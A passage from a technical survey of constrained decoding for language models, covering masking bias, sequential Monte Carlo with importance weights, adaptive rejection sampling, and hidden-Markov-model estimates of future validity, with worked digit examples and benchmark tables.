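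All returned outputs are valid, but the general proof shows only that outputs explored during decoding have the right relative probabilities, not that the distribution over the entire valid set is exact. On 37 problems, most of them similar to those of Park and colleagues, the method's average KL measure was 9.97, compared with 11.46 for masking and 11.90 for ASAp. The measure includes an unknown constant for each problem, so only the differences between methods are meaningful.

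Going back takes less computation than generating several complete outputs. In a test on function names, the method needed about 20% more model calls than masking for an old version of a library and about 60% more for a new version, where many of the names to which the models gave high probability were invalid. Limiting the method to going back at most eight tokens preserved most of the improvement in accuracy but removed the theoretical guarantee.

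### A random walk over partial outputs

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when estimates of future validity are slightly wrong. In one example, a model chooses *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability, and the output must not contain *c*. If the estimates are 10% too high after every *a*, a sampler that relies on them chooses *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This error is small at one step but accumulates over a long output.

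VGB generates text by a random walk on a tree of prefixes. At a prefix x, the walk can add a token v, with weight p(v | x) × F̂(xv), or delete the last token, with weight F̂(x). If we multiply the weights at each prefix x by P(x), the probability that the model writes x, each connection has the same weight in both directions. So in the long run, the walk visits every prefix in proportion to the total weight of its connections.

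A complete output y connects only to the prefix before its last token, and that connection has weight P(y) × F̂(y). A checker can determine whether a finished output is valid, so F̂(y) is exactly 1 for valid outputs and 0 for invalid ones. The walk therefore visits valid outputs in proportion to P(y) and never visits invalid ones. Wrong estimates for unfinished prefixes affect the speed of the walk but not these proportions.

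A mask alone can supply the estimates, with 1 for every completable prefix and 0 for every other. In the three-digit example, a walk that stops at its first complete output returns 299 about 6% more often than 992, whereas masked sampling returns it eight times as often. But the walk takes about 72 moves on average, not counting steps where it stays in place, which saves little here because rejection sampling generates about 83 digits for each valid output. To give the exact proportions, the walk must also run until its position no longer depends on where it started, and its stopping time must not depend on when it first completes an output.

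Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of errors in the estimates, VGB does not become less accurate as outputs get longer. In their experiments with a mask and no trained estimates, it also produced more coherent text than masked sampling.

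## Correcting the bias with weighted partial outputs

A sampler can generate several partial outputs in parallel, rather than moving back and forth over a single one, and give each a weight that corrects for the bias of masking. The weights take almost no extra work because they come from sums that a masked sampler already computes.

### The weight of a masked output

A sampler can draw candidates from a proposal, a distribution that is easy to sample from, and use importance weights to correct for the difference between the proposal and the target distribution. Each candidate's weight is its probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal.

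Here the proposal is masked sampling, which gives a valid output y the probability q(y) = P(y) / (Z₁ × … × Zₙ), where Zₜ is the probability that the mask kept at step t. The target probability is P(y) / P(V). Since P(V) is the same for every output, we can drop it without changing the ratios between weights:

w(y) = P(y) / q(y) = Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ

The weight is therefore the product, over all steps, of the probability that the mask kept.

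In the example of three digits that must sum to 20, the budget-aware mask keeps eight of the ten first digits. After a first digit of k, it keeps k − 1 second digits and then one last digit, so the weight is 0.8 × 0.1(k − 1) × 0.1 = 0.008(k − 1). Masked sampling produces 299 eight times as often as 992, but 992 has eight times the weight.

All eight first digits are equally likely under masked sampling, so k − 1 averages 4.5 and the weights average 0.036, the true probability of validity. The same equality holds for any model and any mask that permits every valid output, because q(y) × w(y) = P(y), and summing P(y) over the valid outputs gives P(V). The average weight in a batch of masked outputs is therefore an unbiased estimate of how often the unmasked model would satisfy the constraint.

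### Why a few particles leave some bias

The simplest way to use the weights is to generate N masked outputs, called particles, and return one of them with probability proportional to its weight. If the particles are 299 and 992, the sampler returns 992 eight times out of nine.

With a single particle, the weight makes no difference, because there is nothing else to choose. With two, both may start with a low digit, and the sampler must still return one of them. The bias disappears only as the number of particles grows:

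| Particles | Probability of returning 299 | Total variation distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.22 |
| 2 | 5.7% | 0.11 |
| 10 | 3.1% | 0.02 |
| No limit | 2.8% | 0 |

Ten particles take 30 digits to write, compared with about 83 for an exact sample by rejection.

The effective sample size measures how evenly the weights are spread. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. It equals N when all N weights are equal and approaches 1 when one particle has nearly all the weight. In the digit example, it is about 79% of N when N is large, so ten particles are about as useful as eight exact samples.

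Other cases are much worse. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, note that the number of particles needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the proposal. In the balanced-parentheses test with Qwen3-8B, the empty string has almost all the probability under the target, but it would take on the order of 20,000 particles to include it.

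### Extending, weighting and resampling

Weighting only finished outputs wastes effort on those that went wrong early. Sequential Monte Carlo updates the weights during generation and moves computation to the more promising prefixes. Loula and colleagues start with N empty particles of weight 1 and repeat three steps until every particle has finished:

1. Extend each unfinished particle by one token with masked sampling.
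2. Multiply its weight by the total probability that the mask kept at that step.
3. Draw N particles from the current set, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to their weights. Give each the average of the old weights.

The third step, resampling, tends to drop light particles and copy heavy ones. Suppose there are four particles with first digits 2, 5, 8 and 9. All have weight 0.8 after the first decoding step. After the second, their weights are 0.08, 0.32, 0.56 and 0.64. Resampling then produces an average of 0.2 copies of the first particle and 1.6 of the last, each with weight 0.4. At the last decoding step, the tokens allowed by the mask always have total probability 0.1, so every particle ends with weight 0.04 and the sampler can return any of them with equal probability.

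Resampling also makes the set less varied, because copies share the same prefix. Loula and colleagues therefore resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, such as a third of N. In this example the effective sample size is 3.1 out of 4, so they would not resample. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) lists several standard ways to choose the copies. These add different amounts of random variation, but all leave the particles with equal weights. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) follows resampling with Markov chain moves that make the copies differ again.

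Resampling can only copy prefixes that already exist among the particles. In the parentheses test, a particle becomes the empty string only by stopping at the first step. With ten particles, the chance that any of them does so is about 1 in 2,000. If none does, no later step can produce the empty string.

### Constraints that act late

The weights carry no information until the mask starts to remove tokens. If the constraint is a limit on a total, the mask may not remove any until near the end of the output.

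In the earlier test, a model writes 30 binary digits, each a 1 with probability 0.7, and at most 15 may be ones. Until a particle contains 15 ones, the mask allows both digits and the particle's weight stays at 1. After that, only zeros are valid, and each further step multiplies the weight by 0.3.

Outputs with fewer than 15 ones make up 38% of the constrained target but only 0.64% of masked outputs. Without resampling, a set of 100 particles has a 53% chance of containing none of these outputs. The effective sample size is about 2.3% of the number of particles, so 100 particles are equivalent to about two exact samples.

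Resampling recovers part of this loss. Particles that have reached the limit quickly lose weight, and copies of particles with fewer ones replace them. But this replacement starts only once some particle has written 15 ones. The remaining particles may then all come from a few that happened to write many zeros, so they share most of their digits.

A mask that permits dead ends can also leave the sampler with nothing valid to return, because every particle may fail. With the looser mask on three digits, which checks only the running total and the finished sum, 64% of particles reach a dead end and their weight becomes zero. With four particles, all four fail in 17% of runs. Using more particles makes total failure less likely, but it doesn't guarantee a valid output unless the mask does.

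### Cheap and costly checks

Some requirements, such as that a program runs without crashing, take too long to test on 100,000 possible next tokens. Loula and colleagues use fast checks, such as a grammar, in the mask, and run slow checks only on the token that each particle draws. A slow check scores the partial output, and the sampler multiplies the particle's weight by the new score divided by the old one. If the check only passes or fails, a failure reduces the weight to zero.

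They tested this on four tasks:

- In goal inference, the model translates a description of a robot's goal into a planning language. The costly check simulates a given plan and tests whether the result matches the stated goal.
- In molecule design, the model writes a drug-like molecule in a chemical notation, and the check tests whether the partial molecule is chemically possible.
- In data science, the model writes Python code. The check runs all complete statements so far on the test case and looks for errors.
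- In the SQL task, the check tests whether each column belongs to one of the tables in the query.

The data science task used no grammar mask, because its model, Llama 3 70B, reliably wrote correct Python syntax. The other tasks used versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Each weighted method used ten particles. All scores run from 0 to 1. They measure drug-likeness for the molecule task and accuracy for the other tasks.

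| Method | Goals | Molecules | Data science | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Mask | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Mask and weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Mask, weights and resampling | 0.401 | 0.205 | – | 0.596 |
| Mask and costly check | 0.289 | 0.392 | – | 0.581 |
| Mask, costly check and weights | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.346 | 0.618 |
| All four | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

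Correcting the mask's bias raised scores by about 0.04 on molecules and SQL but did not improve them on goals. Adding a computationally intensive check to the mask instead of this correction raised scores by about 0.20 on goals and molecules, but by only 0.02 on SQL. Loula and colleagues conclude that masking may distort these tasks less than ordinary prose. The checks also change the target, because they add requirements that are not in the grammar. Most of the gain on the three tasks other than SQL therefore comes from better information about which outputs are good, and only a small part comes from following the model's probabilities more closely.

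On the goals task, resampling raised the score from 0.083 to 0.401 even without a check that takes a lot of computation. On three of the four tasks, the full method used a tenth as many particles as the version without resampling and did at least as well. On the data science task, the sampler extended each particle by one line of code at a time instead of one token, so that it compared programs at similar stages.

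The slow checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token. Loula and colleagues call this overhead minimal, partly because the checks run on CPUs, which are cheaper than GPUs. But 30 milliseconds is several times the 6 milliseconds per token that Dong and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B without a mask, though on a different system.

Loula and colleagues tested fidelity directly by estimating each method's KL divergence from the target. Methods that used the weights came closer to the target than those without them. However, they used only one problem per task for these estimates, because the measure is not comparable between problems.

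### Testing only the tokens that the sampler draws

Computing the weight seems to require testing the whole vocabulary at every step, since Zₜ is a sum over all permitted tokens. The engines for grammars and automata avoid most of that work by preparing masks in advance, but they cannot do this for an arbitrary checking program. Lipkin and colleagues developed adaptive weighted rejection sampling for such cases. At each step it works as follows:

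1. Draw a token from the model's distribution and test it. If it is invalid, remove it, rescale the rest and draw again. The first valid token becomes the next token of the output.
2. Continue in the same way, with the invalid tokens still removed, until another valid token appears. This may be the same one. Its only purpose is to help estimate Zₜ.
3. Let r be the total original probability of the tokens rejected in the first round, and n the number rejected in both rounds. The estimate of Zₜ is (1 − r) / (n + 1).

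The token from the first round has the same distribution as in masked sampling, and the estimate equals Zₜ on average. For the first of our three digits, Zₜ is 0.8. With probability 0.64, neither round draws a 0 or a 1, and the estimate is 1. If the first round rejects one digit and the second rejects none, the estimate is 0.9 / 2 = 0.45. Averaging over all cases gives exactly 0.8.

The second round is necessary because the number of attempts in a single round gives a biased estimate of Zₜ. Suppose valid tokens hold half the probability and the sampler can draw rejected tokens again. One divided by the number of attempts then averages 0.69 instead of 0.5. Sequential Monte Carlo still converges to the target with random estimates of Zₜ, as long as they are right on average. The randomness only makes the weights less even.

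The method typically tests two or three tokens per step. It takes longer when many invalid tokens are each about as probable as all the valid ones together, which happens less often with better models. On a task with complex text patterns, sampling this way without weights took 0.13 seconds per output, compared with 6.91 seconds for testing the whole vocabulary, with about the same accuracy. This speedup of roughly 50 times is relative to a plain Python loop, not an engine with prepared masks.

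Lipkin and colleagues compared methods on five tasks, mostly with Llama 3.1 8B or its instruction-tuned version. Each cell gives the score and the seconds per example. The first method produces one output with the same distribution as masked sampling. The next two use ten unmasked particles, and the last uses five.

| Task | One output, no weights | Unmasked, checked at the end | Unmasked, checked at every token | Adaptive weighted rejection |
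|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 0.569 / 1.1 | 0.600 / 2.8 | 0.596 / 2.9 | 0.608 / 5.3 |
| JSON | 0.781 / 3.8 | 0.845 / 6.2 | 0.866 / 6.3 | 0.903 / 10.5 |
| Goals | 0.180 / 0.8 | 0.205 / 4.6 | 0.479 / 3.2 | 0.528 / 2.6 |
| Molecules | 0.568 / 0.6 | 0.539 / 2.0 | 0.549 / 2.0 | 0.568 / 1.5 |
| Text patterns | 0.993 / 0.1 | 0.781 / 0.3 | 0.796 / 0.2 | 0.990 / 0.4 |

Weights and resampling raised the score on SQL, JSON and goals but not on molecules or text patterns. Lipkin and colleagues explain that the checkers for molecules and text patterns accept a prefix only if it can be completed. The JSON checker misses some violations until the document is finished, and the JSON score is the share of valid documents. On that task, at least, the particles helped mainly by replacing outputs that had reached a dead end.

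The method was also slower than the unmasked ones on SQL and JSON, even with half as many particles, and its lead on SQL is within the margin of error. However, Lipkin and colleagues report that across different numbers of particles, it reached higher accuracy in less time than unmasked particles on every task.

### Accepting an output with probability equal to its weight

The weight of a masked output is a product of probabilities, so it lies between 0 and 1. In *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*, Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025) use this weight as an acceptance probability. Their method, dynamic importance sampling, generates a masked output y and accepts it with probability w(y). The chance of generating and accepting y is q(y) × w(y) = P(y), so accepted outputs follow the constrained target exactly.

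This method needs as many attempts on average as plain rejection sampling. In the digit example, the weights average 0.036, so it takes about 28 attempts. But unlike in plain rejection sampling, every attempt is valid, which allows a fallback. After K rejections, the method generates K new masked outputs and returns one of them, chosen with probability proportional to its weight. With K = 4, the digit example would use the fallback 86% of the time and need about seven outputs on average, but the output distribution would be only approximately correct.

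Ye and colleagues built the method for fixed lists of allowed outputs, such as product names or article titles. Earlier systems stored such a list as a prefix tree on the CPU and had to transfer data between the CPU and the GPU at every token. Their method instead keeps a sorted list on the GPU and uses binary search to test whether each of the model's 50 most probable next tokens continues an allowed output. It discards valid tokens ranked below the top 50, as top-k sampling would.

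In one test, Llama 3.2 3B answered 400 queries by naming an entry from a list of 4.6 million:

| Method | Relevance score | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.340 | 20 |
| Prefix tree | 0.600 | 172 |
| Dynamic importance sampling, K = 1 | 0.640 | 20 |
| Dynamic importance sampling, K = 2 | 0.683 | 38 |
| Dynamic importance sampling, K = 4 | 0.735 | 77 |

Ye and colleagues expect the prefix tree and K = 1 to perform the same, so the gap of 0.04 between them suggests how noisy the scores are. The gain at K = 4 is larger than that gap. In a fact-checking test with 1,535 queries, the score rose only from 0.270 at K = 1 to 0.295 at K = 4. The test took 305 seconds with K = 4 and 235 with the prefix tree. On six datasets that ask which Wikipedia page a name refers to, a model fine-tuned for the task averaged 0.768 with a prefix tree, 0.797 with K = 2 and 0.800 with K = 4.

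### Building a proposal around an unconstrained output

A proposal can also be made without a mask. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* starts with a complete text x that the model wrote without constraints. For each position, the method computes the probability of every possible token given all the other tokens of x, including later ones. It then treats the positions as independent.

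Conditioning a distribution that treats tokens as independent on a constraint is much easier than conditioning a language model. The method translates the constraint into a circuit of AND and OR gates, with the token probabilities as inputs. It multiplies at AND gates and adds at OR gates, which gives the total probability of all valid texts. It can then draw a valid text y by working back down through the circuit.

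The positions are not really independent, so y may combine words that each fit the original text but not one another. Weights correct for this. Write r(y | x) for the probability of y under the independent distribution built around x, and r*(y | x) for the same probability after conditioning on validity. The weight is

w = P(y) × r(x | y) / (P(x) × r*(y | x))

The factor r(x | y) measures how likely the reverse process is to lead from y back to x. It is needed because many starting texts can lead to the same y. The sampler generates several pairs of x and y and returns one y with probability proportional to its weight. The output is always valid, and its distribution approaches the target as the number of pairs grows.

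In the three-digit example, the model's digits are independent, so the conditioned distribution is the constrained target. Every weight is then 0.001 × 0.001 / (0.001 × 1/36) = 0.036, and a single draw is an exact sample. For ordinary text, the first step can take a lot of computation because the published algorithm scores every text that differs from x in one token. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, that is about 2.6 million texts.

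On a task where a small neural network had to find the path with the lowest total weight across a game map, the method raised the share of correct answers from 62.0% to 78.1% and made every path valid. Generating many unconstrained outputs and resampling them gave 69.1% correct answers and 84.5% valid paths.

The method also solved every puzzle in a set of Sudokus with ten empty cells, using Llama 3 8B, while GPT-4o mini solved 45% without constraints. But a proper Sudoku has only one solution, so any method that guarantees a valid answer would score 100%.

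A test on toxic language is more informative, because a ban on a list of offensive words leaves almost all texts valid. For toxic prompts, the chance that at least one of several continuations was toxic fell from 38.3% to 32.4% with an ordinary mask and to 28.0% with this method. The two constrained versions were equally fluent, as measured by a larger model. Both excluded the same words, so the further drop must come from how the method chose the rest of the text.

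### Measurements from 2026

In *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026) used particles to make small models produce particular grammatical constructions, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing", in conversations with learners of English. They sampled the particles from the unmasked model. While a sentence is unfinished, a quick check raises a particle's weight if the word "enjoy" appears, and a full grammatical analysis runs once at the end.

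With eight particles, Qwen2 0.5B produced the right construction 98% of the time, compared with 58% with one. The best earlier result was 96%, from a model 140 times larger. Requiring several constructions at once was harder. These are the percentages of required constructions that Llama 3.1 8B produced:

| Particles | One construction | Six constructions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 38 |
| 2 | 73 | 38 |
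| 4 | 80 | 60 |
| 8 | 83 | 67 |
| 32 | 87 | 68 |

With 32 particles, Llama 3.1 8B generated 60 words per minute, slower than a typical learner reads. McCurdy and colleagues always return the particle with the highest weight instead of drawing one at random, so their figures measure how well the method finds a suitable sentence, not how closely its outputs follow the target distribution.

The same weights can also combine two prompts. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for completions that are probable after both "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying the two next-token distributions and rescaling at every step has the same fault as masking. It gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", because many sentences can start with "a" but few of them suit both prompts. Chan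 and colleagues also scored completions using a prompt that asked for a "physicist and author". Those scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the products of whole-sentence probabilities, but only 0.09 with the scores from the step-by-step version.

On 500 SQL questions, Dang and colleagues found that increasing the number of particles from one to eight raised accuracy from 59.8% to 67.2% with ordinary masks and from 59.0% to 69.0% with budget-aware masks. Proposals based on a hidden Markov model, which estimates future validity, reached 67.9% with four particles, compared with 65.4% for ordinary masks.

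Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) report less favorable results in *GrammarRL*. They ran sequential Monte Carlo with ten particles on Llama 3.2 1B and compared the highest-weight particle with the output of greedy decoding under the same grammar. For finding names in text, sequential Monte Carlo scored 0.578 and greedy decoding 0.434, but a beam search with three partial outputs scored 0.586 with about a third of the computation. For translating English into the written notation of a sign language, sequential Monte Carlo scored 0.236 and greedy decoding 0.339. Sequential Monte Carlo also used a check of whether the output covered the content words of the input, so the weights may not be the cause of the poor result.

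## Estimating the chance that a partial output will end validly

Particles need less correction if the sampler that extends them favors tokens likely to lead to a valid output. The correct rule multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the output will end validly if that token is chosen. A sampler can approximate this rule by choosing token v after prefix x with probability proportional to p(v | x) × F̂(xv), where F̂(xv) is an estimate of that chance. Masked sampling is a crude version that sets F̂(xv) to 1 for every permitted token and 0 for every other.

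### Adding up probabilities from the end

A budget-aware mask works backward from the end of the output and records, for each automaton state, whether a valid ending is still possible. The same recursion can compute the probability of a valid ending by summing probabilities instead of recording yes or no.

In the example of three digits that must sum to 20, let βₜ(s) be the probability that a total of s after t digits becomes 20 after the third. The recursion is:

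β₃(s) = 1 if s = 20, and 0 otherwise

βₜ₋₁(s) = sum over digits d of 0.1 × βₜ(s + d)

After two digits, β₂ is 0.1 for every total from 11 to 20 and 0 for all others. For a first digit k, k − 1 second digits lead to one of those totals, so β₁(k) = (k − 1) × 0.1 × 0.1 = (k − 1)/100. These are the true future validities, so the sampler gives each first digit its correct probability of (k − 1)/36.

For a language model, whose probabilities depend on the whole prefix, the same calculation would need a separate value for every prefix.

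### A hidden Markov model as a stand-in

One solution is to run the recursion on a simpler model that imitates the language model. A hidden Markov model (HMM) generates text by moving between a fixed number of hidden states. At each step, it picks a new state with probabilities that depend only on the previous state, and then a token with probabilities that depend only on the new state. Once we know the current hidden state, the earlier tokens tell us nothing more about the later ones. The recursion therefore needs one value for each pair of hidden state z and automaton state s:

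βₜ₋₁(z, s) = sum over z′ and v of P(z′ | z) × P(v | z′) × βₜ(z′, s′)

Here s′ is the state the automaton reaches from s after reading v. To estimate the future validity of a prefix, the program computes how likely each hidden state is, given the tokens so far, and averages the β values, weighted by those probabilities. The language model still supplies p(v | x), and the HMM supplies only F̂. The uniform digit model is an HMM with a single hidden state, which is why the recursion was exact there.

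Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach as GeLaTo in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*. They sampled texts of 32 tokens from GPT2-large, an older and fairly small language model, and trained an HMM with 4,096 hidden states to give those texts a high probability. The training involves no constraint, so the same HMM works for many constraints. The earlier methods FUDGE and NADO also multiply by an estimate of future validity, but they get it from a neural network that must be retrained for each new type of constraint.

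The main test required a sentence containing three to five given words in any inflected form, such as "catch", "frisbee" and "snow". The recursion has to track which words are still missing, so the computation roughly doubles with each additional required word. Every sentence GeLaTo produced contained all the required words. It scored 30.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written sentences, compared with 26.2 for NADO. On a separate test set, a search method with its own lookahead scored 28.6 to GeLaTo's 29.0, but it took 473 to 614 seconds per sentence, while GeLaTo took 70 to 143 seconds at its slowest setting.

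Zhang and colleagues used beam search to find one probable sentence for each list of words. The scores therefore measure how useful the HMM's guidance is, not how closely the outputs follow the constrained target. The HMM's fit to GPT2-large still mattered, since BLEU rose as that fit improved during training.

They changed the formula for a version of GPT2-large that they had fine-tuned to write sentences from lists of keywords. Such a model already favors tokens that lead to the keywords, so multiplying its probabilities by the chance of a valid ending would count the constraint twice. Instead, they conditioned the HMM on the constraint and took a weighted geometric average of the two models' next-token probabilities, with a weight of 0.3 on the HMM. This raised BLEU on the test set to 34.1.

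### Larger constraints

Ctrl-G, a successor from 2024, replaced lists of keywords with any constraint that a deterministic automaton can check, including lengths and gaps in a text. According to *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the computation needed for Ctrl-G's recursion is proportional to the number of tokens, the number of transitions in the automaton and the square of the number of hidden states. Combining two constraints can multiply their transition counts, so the automaton quickly becomes the bottleneck.

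One application is household plans for robots, which must follow a data format and list actions that are possible in the order given. For example, a robot has to open the dishwasher before it can put a plate inside. For a typical task, a single automaton for both requirements would have 350 million states, and the recursion would need 107 terabytes of memory.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues therefore use one automaton to check the format token by token and another to check the order of whole actions. Each automaton has its own HMM. The two automata have 57,000 states in total, and the recursion needs 1.6 gigabytes. The split doesn't change the constraint as long as every sequence of actions has exactly one tokenization, which the format automaton enforces.

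On 100 household tasks, Llama 3.1 8B achieved none of the goals, either by itself or with the format enforced. With both automata, it achieved 47, and all 100 plans ran to the end in the simulator. The other 53 plans missed at least part of the goal.

### Using the stand-in to guide particles

A hidden Markov model (HMM) only approximates the language model, so sampling with its estimates is still somewhat biased. Dang and colleagues correct for this with importance weights. Their proposal distribution is a weighted geometric average of the language model's next-token probabilities and those of an HMM conditioned on the constraint.

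The particles' weights can also include the HMM's estimate, so that resampling favors prefixes that are more likely to end validly, even before the mask has removed any tokens. This addresses constraints whose masks remove tokens only late in the output. In the earlier test with at most 15 ones among 30 binary digits, an estimate of future validity would start to fall with the first 1. When the task was to write sentences with given words, including the estimate in the weights improved the results further.

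The gains on database queries were small. These are the percentages of 500 questions for which the query written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct returned the right result:

| Proposal | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 59.8 | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| Budget-aware mask | 59.0 | 66.8 | 69.0 |
| Hidden Markov model | 56.2 | 67.9 | 69.1 |

With eight particles, the HMM scored 1.9 points higher than ordinary masks but only 0.1 points higher than budget-aware masks, a difference of less than one question. Most of the gain therefore came from accounting for the token budget. With one particle, the HMM scored lower than both kinds of mask. Dang and colleagues explain that resampling can't correct a single particle, but this is also true of a single masked particle, so the HMM's guidance probably made the first draft slightly worse in this task.

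The HMM also slows generation. In the function-call test, each token took 3.1 times as long as without constraints when the HMM had 1,024 hidden states, the size used for the queries, and 10.2 times as long when it had 16,384. With a budget-aware mask, each token took 1.1 times as long. Eight masked particles scored higher than four guided by the HMM (69.0% versus 67.9%), and they also take less time if time grows in proportion to the number of particles.

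The case for the HMM is stronger on function calls in JSON. With 16 particles, ordinary masks reached 69.7% accuracy, against 71.5% for the small HMM and 71.6% for the large one. The large HMM reached 71.5% with only eight particles. Part of the lead over ordinary masks comes from validity, since those masks still let some invalid outputs through. Generating two million training texts for an HMM took about two GPU hours, and training it took up to three more.

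### Automata with several paths for one text

Ctrl-G needs a deterministic automaton, which can be far larger than an equivalent nondeterministic one. In a nondeterministic automaton, several paths can accept the same text, so a recursion over the automaton may count that text more than once.

Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, consider a constraint requiring the names Alice and Bob to appear two positions apart. The text "Alice Bob Bob Alice" satisfies it in two ways, with the first and third words and with the second and fourth, so a recursion that sums over paths counts the text twice. The method of Dang and colleagues has this fault, but its importance weights correct for it.

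To count each text only once, Sun and Meel put the automaton's states in a fixed order, and when several states can lead to the same valid ending, they count it only for the first. There are too many valid endings to list, so the program works backward through the automaton and keeps a random sample of endings for each combination of automaton state and hidden state. It estimates the total probability of the valid endings from these samples.

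They prove that the estimates are probably within a chosen relative error ε of the HMM's true values. For outputs of n tokens, the output distribution is then within a total variation distance of n × ε from the one that exact HMM values would give. Their experiments used ε = 0.1 and up to 64 tokens, for which the bound is 6.4. This is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 4,000 times as long, because the running time grows with 1/ε². The estimates were much more accurate than guaranteed in the 232 of 500 cases where an exact calculation finished in time, with a largest error of about 0.3%. Neither the theorem nor this test accounts for differences between the HMM and the language model.

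The 500 test constraints came from ten families chosen because they need large deterministic automata. With the small open model Gemma-4-E2B and a limit of 256 seconds, the results were:

| Method | Constraint satisfied | Seconds per output | Quality (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 45.4% | 1.0 | 2.70 |
| Mask (XGrammar) | 100% | 2.5 | 1.84 |
| Ctrl-G | 43.4% | 155.6 | 2.71 |
| Sampled endings | 100% | 28.5 | 2.48 |

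A judge model rated the quality of the outputs that satisfied the constraint. In one example that explains the low rating for masks, the text had to repeat a keyword on both sides of the word "and". With the mask, the model finished its sentence, wrote "end" dozens of times, and added "and uses" only near the length limit. The mask let the model postpone the requirement for as long as it could still be met. With sampled endings, the model wrote an ordinary sentence about an actress who "uses" a curling iron and then "uses" the hairstyle in a film.

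Ctrl-G mostly failed on the larger constraints, so its average quality covers easier cases. This is a likelier reason for its slightly higher average than its exact HMM values, which Sun and Meel credit, because an error of 0.3% would hardly change the text.

### Valid outputs from a bad estimate

Whether the outputs are valid depends only on where the estimate F̂ is zero. If F̂ is zero for every token that cannot lead to a valid ending within the budget, the sampler never chooses such a token. If F̂ is also positive for every other token, it doesn't exclude any valid output. In the HMM methods, the automaton determines the zeros as long as the HMM gives every token a positive probability, so the outputs are valid even if the HMM is badly trained.

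An inaccurate HMM can still distort the probabilities of the valid outputs. Suppose an HMM for the three-digit example gives 9 a probability of 0.28 and every other digit 0.08, when the true probability of each digit is 0.1. After a first digit of 2, both remaining digits must be 9, so the HMM's estimate of the chance of a valid ending is 0.28² = 0.0784 instead of 0.01. After a first digit of 9, its estimate is 0.0832 instead of 0.08. The sampler then returns 299 about 15% of the time, compared with 12.5% under masked sampling and 2.8% under the target. Outputs that end in 9 make up 55% of the total instead of 22%. Every output is valid, but the total variation distance from the target is 0.33, compared with 0.22 for masked sampling.

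Nie and colleagues prove a bound on this kind of error. As before, F̄ is the average future validity of the permitted tokens. If every estimate is within δ of the true value, and δ is less than F̄, the total variation distance at that step is at most

δ / (F̄ − δ)

For the first of the three digits, F̄ is 0.045. If every estimate is within 0.005 of the true value, the distance is at most 0.125, but with errors of up to 0.0225 the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing. Small absolute errors can therefore matter when valid endings are rare. Relative errors are easier to interpret because their bound doesn't depend on F̄. If every estimate is within a fraction ε of the true value, the distance is at most ε / (1 − ε). The distance for a whole output is at most the sum of the average distances at each step.

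An error that multiplies every estimate by the same factor does no harm, because rescaling removes it.

### Looking ahead with the language model

The language model itself can also provide estimates. For each permitted token v, the simplest method adds up the probabilities of the tokens that the mask would permit immediately after v. Like ASAp's estimates, this total is never below the true future validity.

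In the three-digit example, the total after a first digit k is (k − 1)/10. This is ten times the true future validity for every k, so the sampler still follows the target exactly. With four digits that must sum to 20, one step of lookahead is not enough. A first digit of 6 leaves 75 valid endings and a first digit of 0 leaves 36, but the lookahead estimates are 1 and 0.8.

Running the model after every candidate token takes a lot of computation. Nie and colleagues therefore also tested a cheaper version that reuses the probabilities from the current position as if they applied to the next. A third method is to let the model write several trial continuations after each candidate, without a mask, and use the share that end validly. They compared these estimates on the 988 strings of balanced parentheses with their toy language model:

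| Estimate of future validity | Distance from the target | Extra model runs per position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every permitted token | 0.418 | 0 |
| One step ahead, reused probabilities | 0.359 | 0 |
| One step ahead, new probabilities | 0.290 | 1.4 |
| Four trial continuations | 0.047 | 43.2 |
| Eight trial continuations | 0.018 | 86.4 |
| Exact value | 0.014 | 0 |

A recursion computes the exact values before generation. These values should bring the distance to zero, so the remaining 0.014 is probably noise from measuring it with 10,000 samples. Eight trial continuations were therefore almost as good as the exact values, but they would make generation far too slow for normal use.

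Trial continuations give good estimates for the toy model because it often ends validly. But after a first digit of 2 in the three-digit example, only one continuation in 100 is valid, and estimating that share to within about 10% of its value takes about 10,000 trials. With Qwen3-8B, which almost never wrote a valid string of parentheses without a mask, practically every trial would fail.

The low-compute one-step lookahead made the results slightly worse on three small JSON languages, raising the distance from 0.575 to 0.622, from 0.820 to 0.843, and from 0.847 to 0.878. Nie and colleagues explain that looking one step ahead can be misleading when a single choice completely changes what may follow. Suppose a status can be `ok`, which only a closing quotation mark can follow, or `err`, which only `or` can follow. The low-compute version scores `ok` by the probability of a quotation mark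 at the current position, where a word is more likely. That probability has little to do with how likely the model is to close the string after `ok`.

However, these JSON results are not very reliable. In the third language, which has 24 objects, even the exact values left a distance of 0.601. Nie and colleagues attribute this to sampling variance, but 10,000 exact samples from 24 objects would typically be within about 0.02 of the target. In their separate experiments with Qwen3-8B, which are more convincing, exact values removed the bias on JSON languages with up to 2,000 objects. When they built these values into speculative decoding for the four smallest languages, the samples were within 0.0052 of the target.

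### A correction learned from the parser's state

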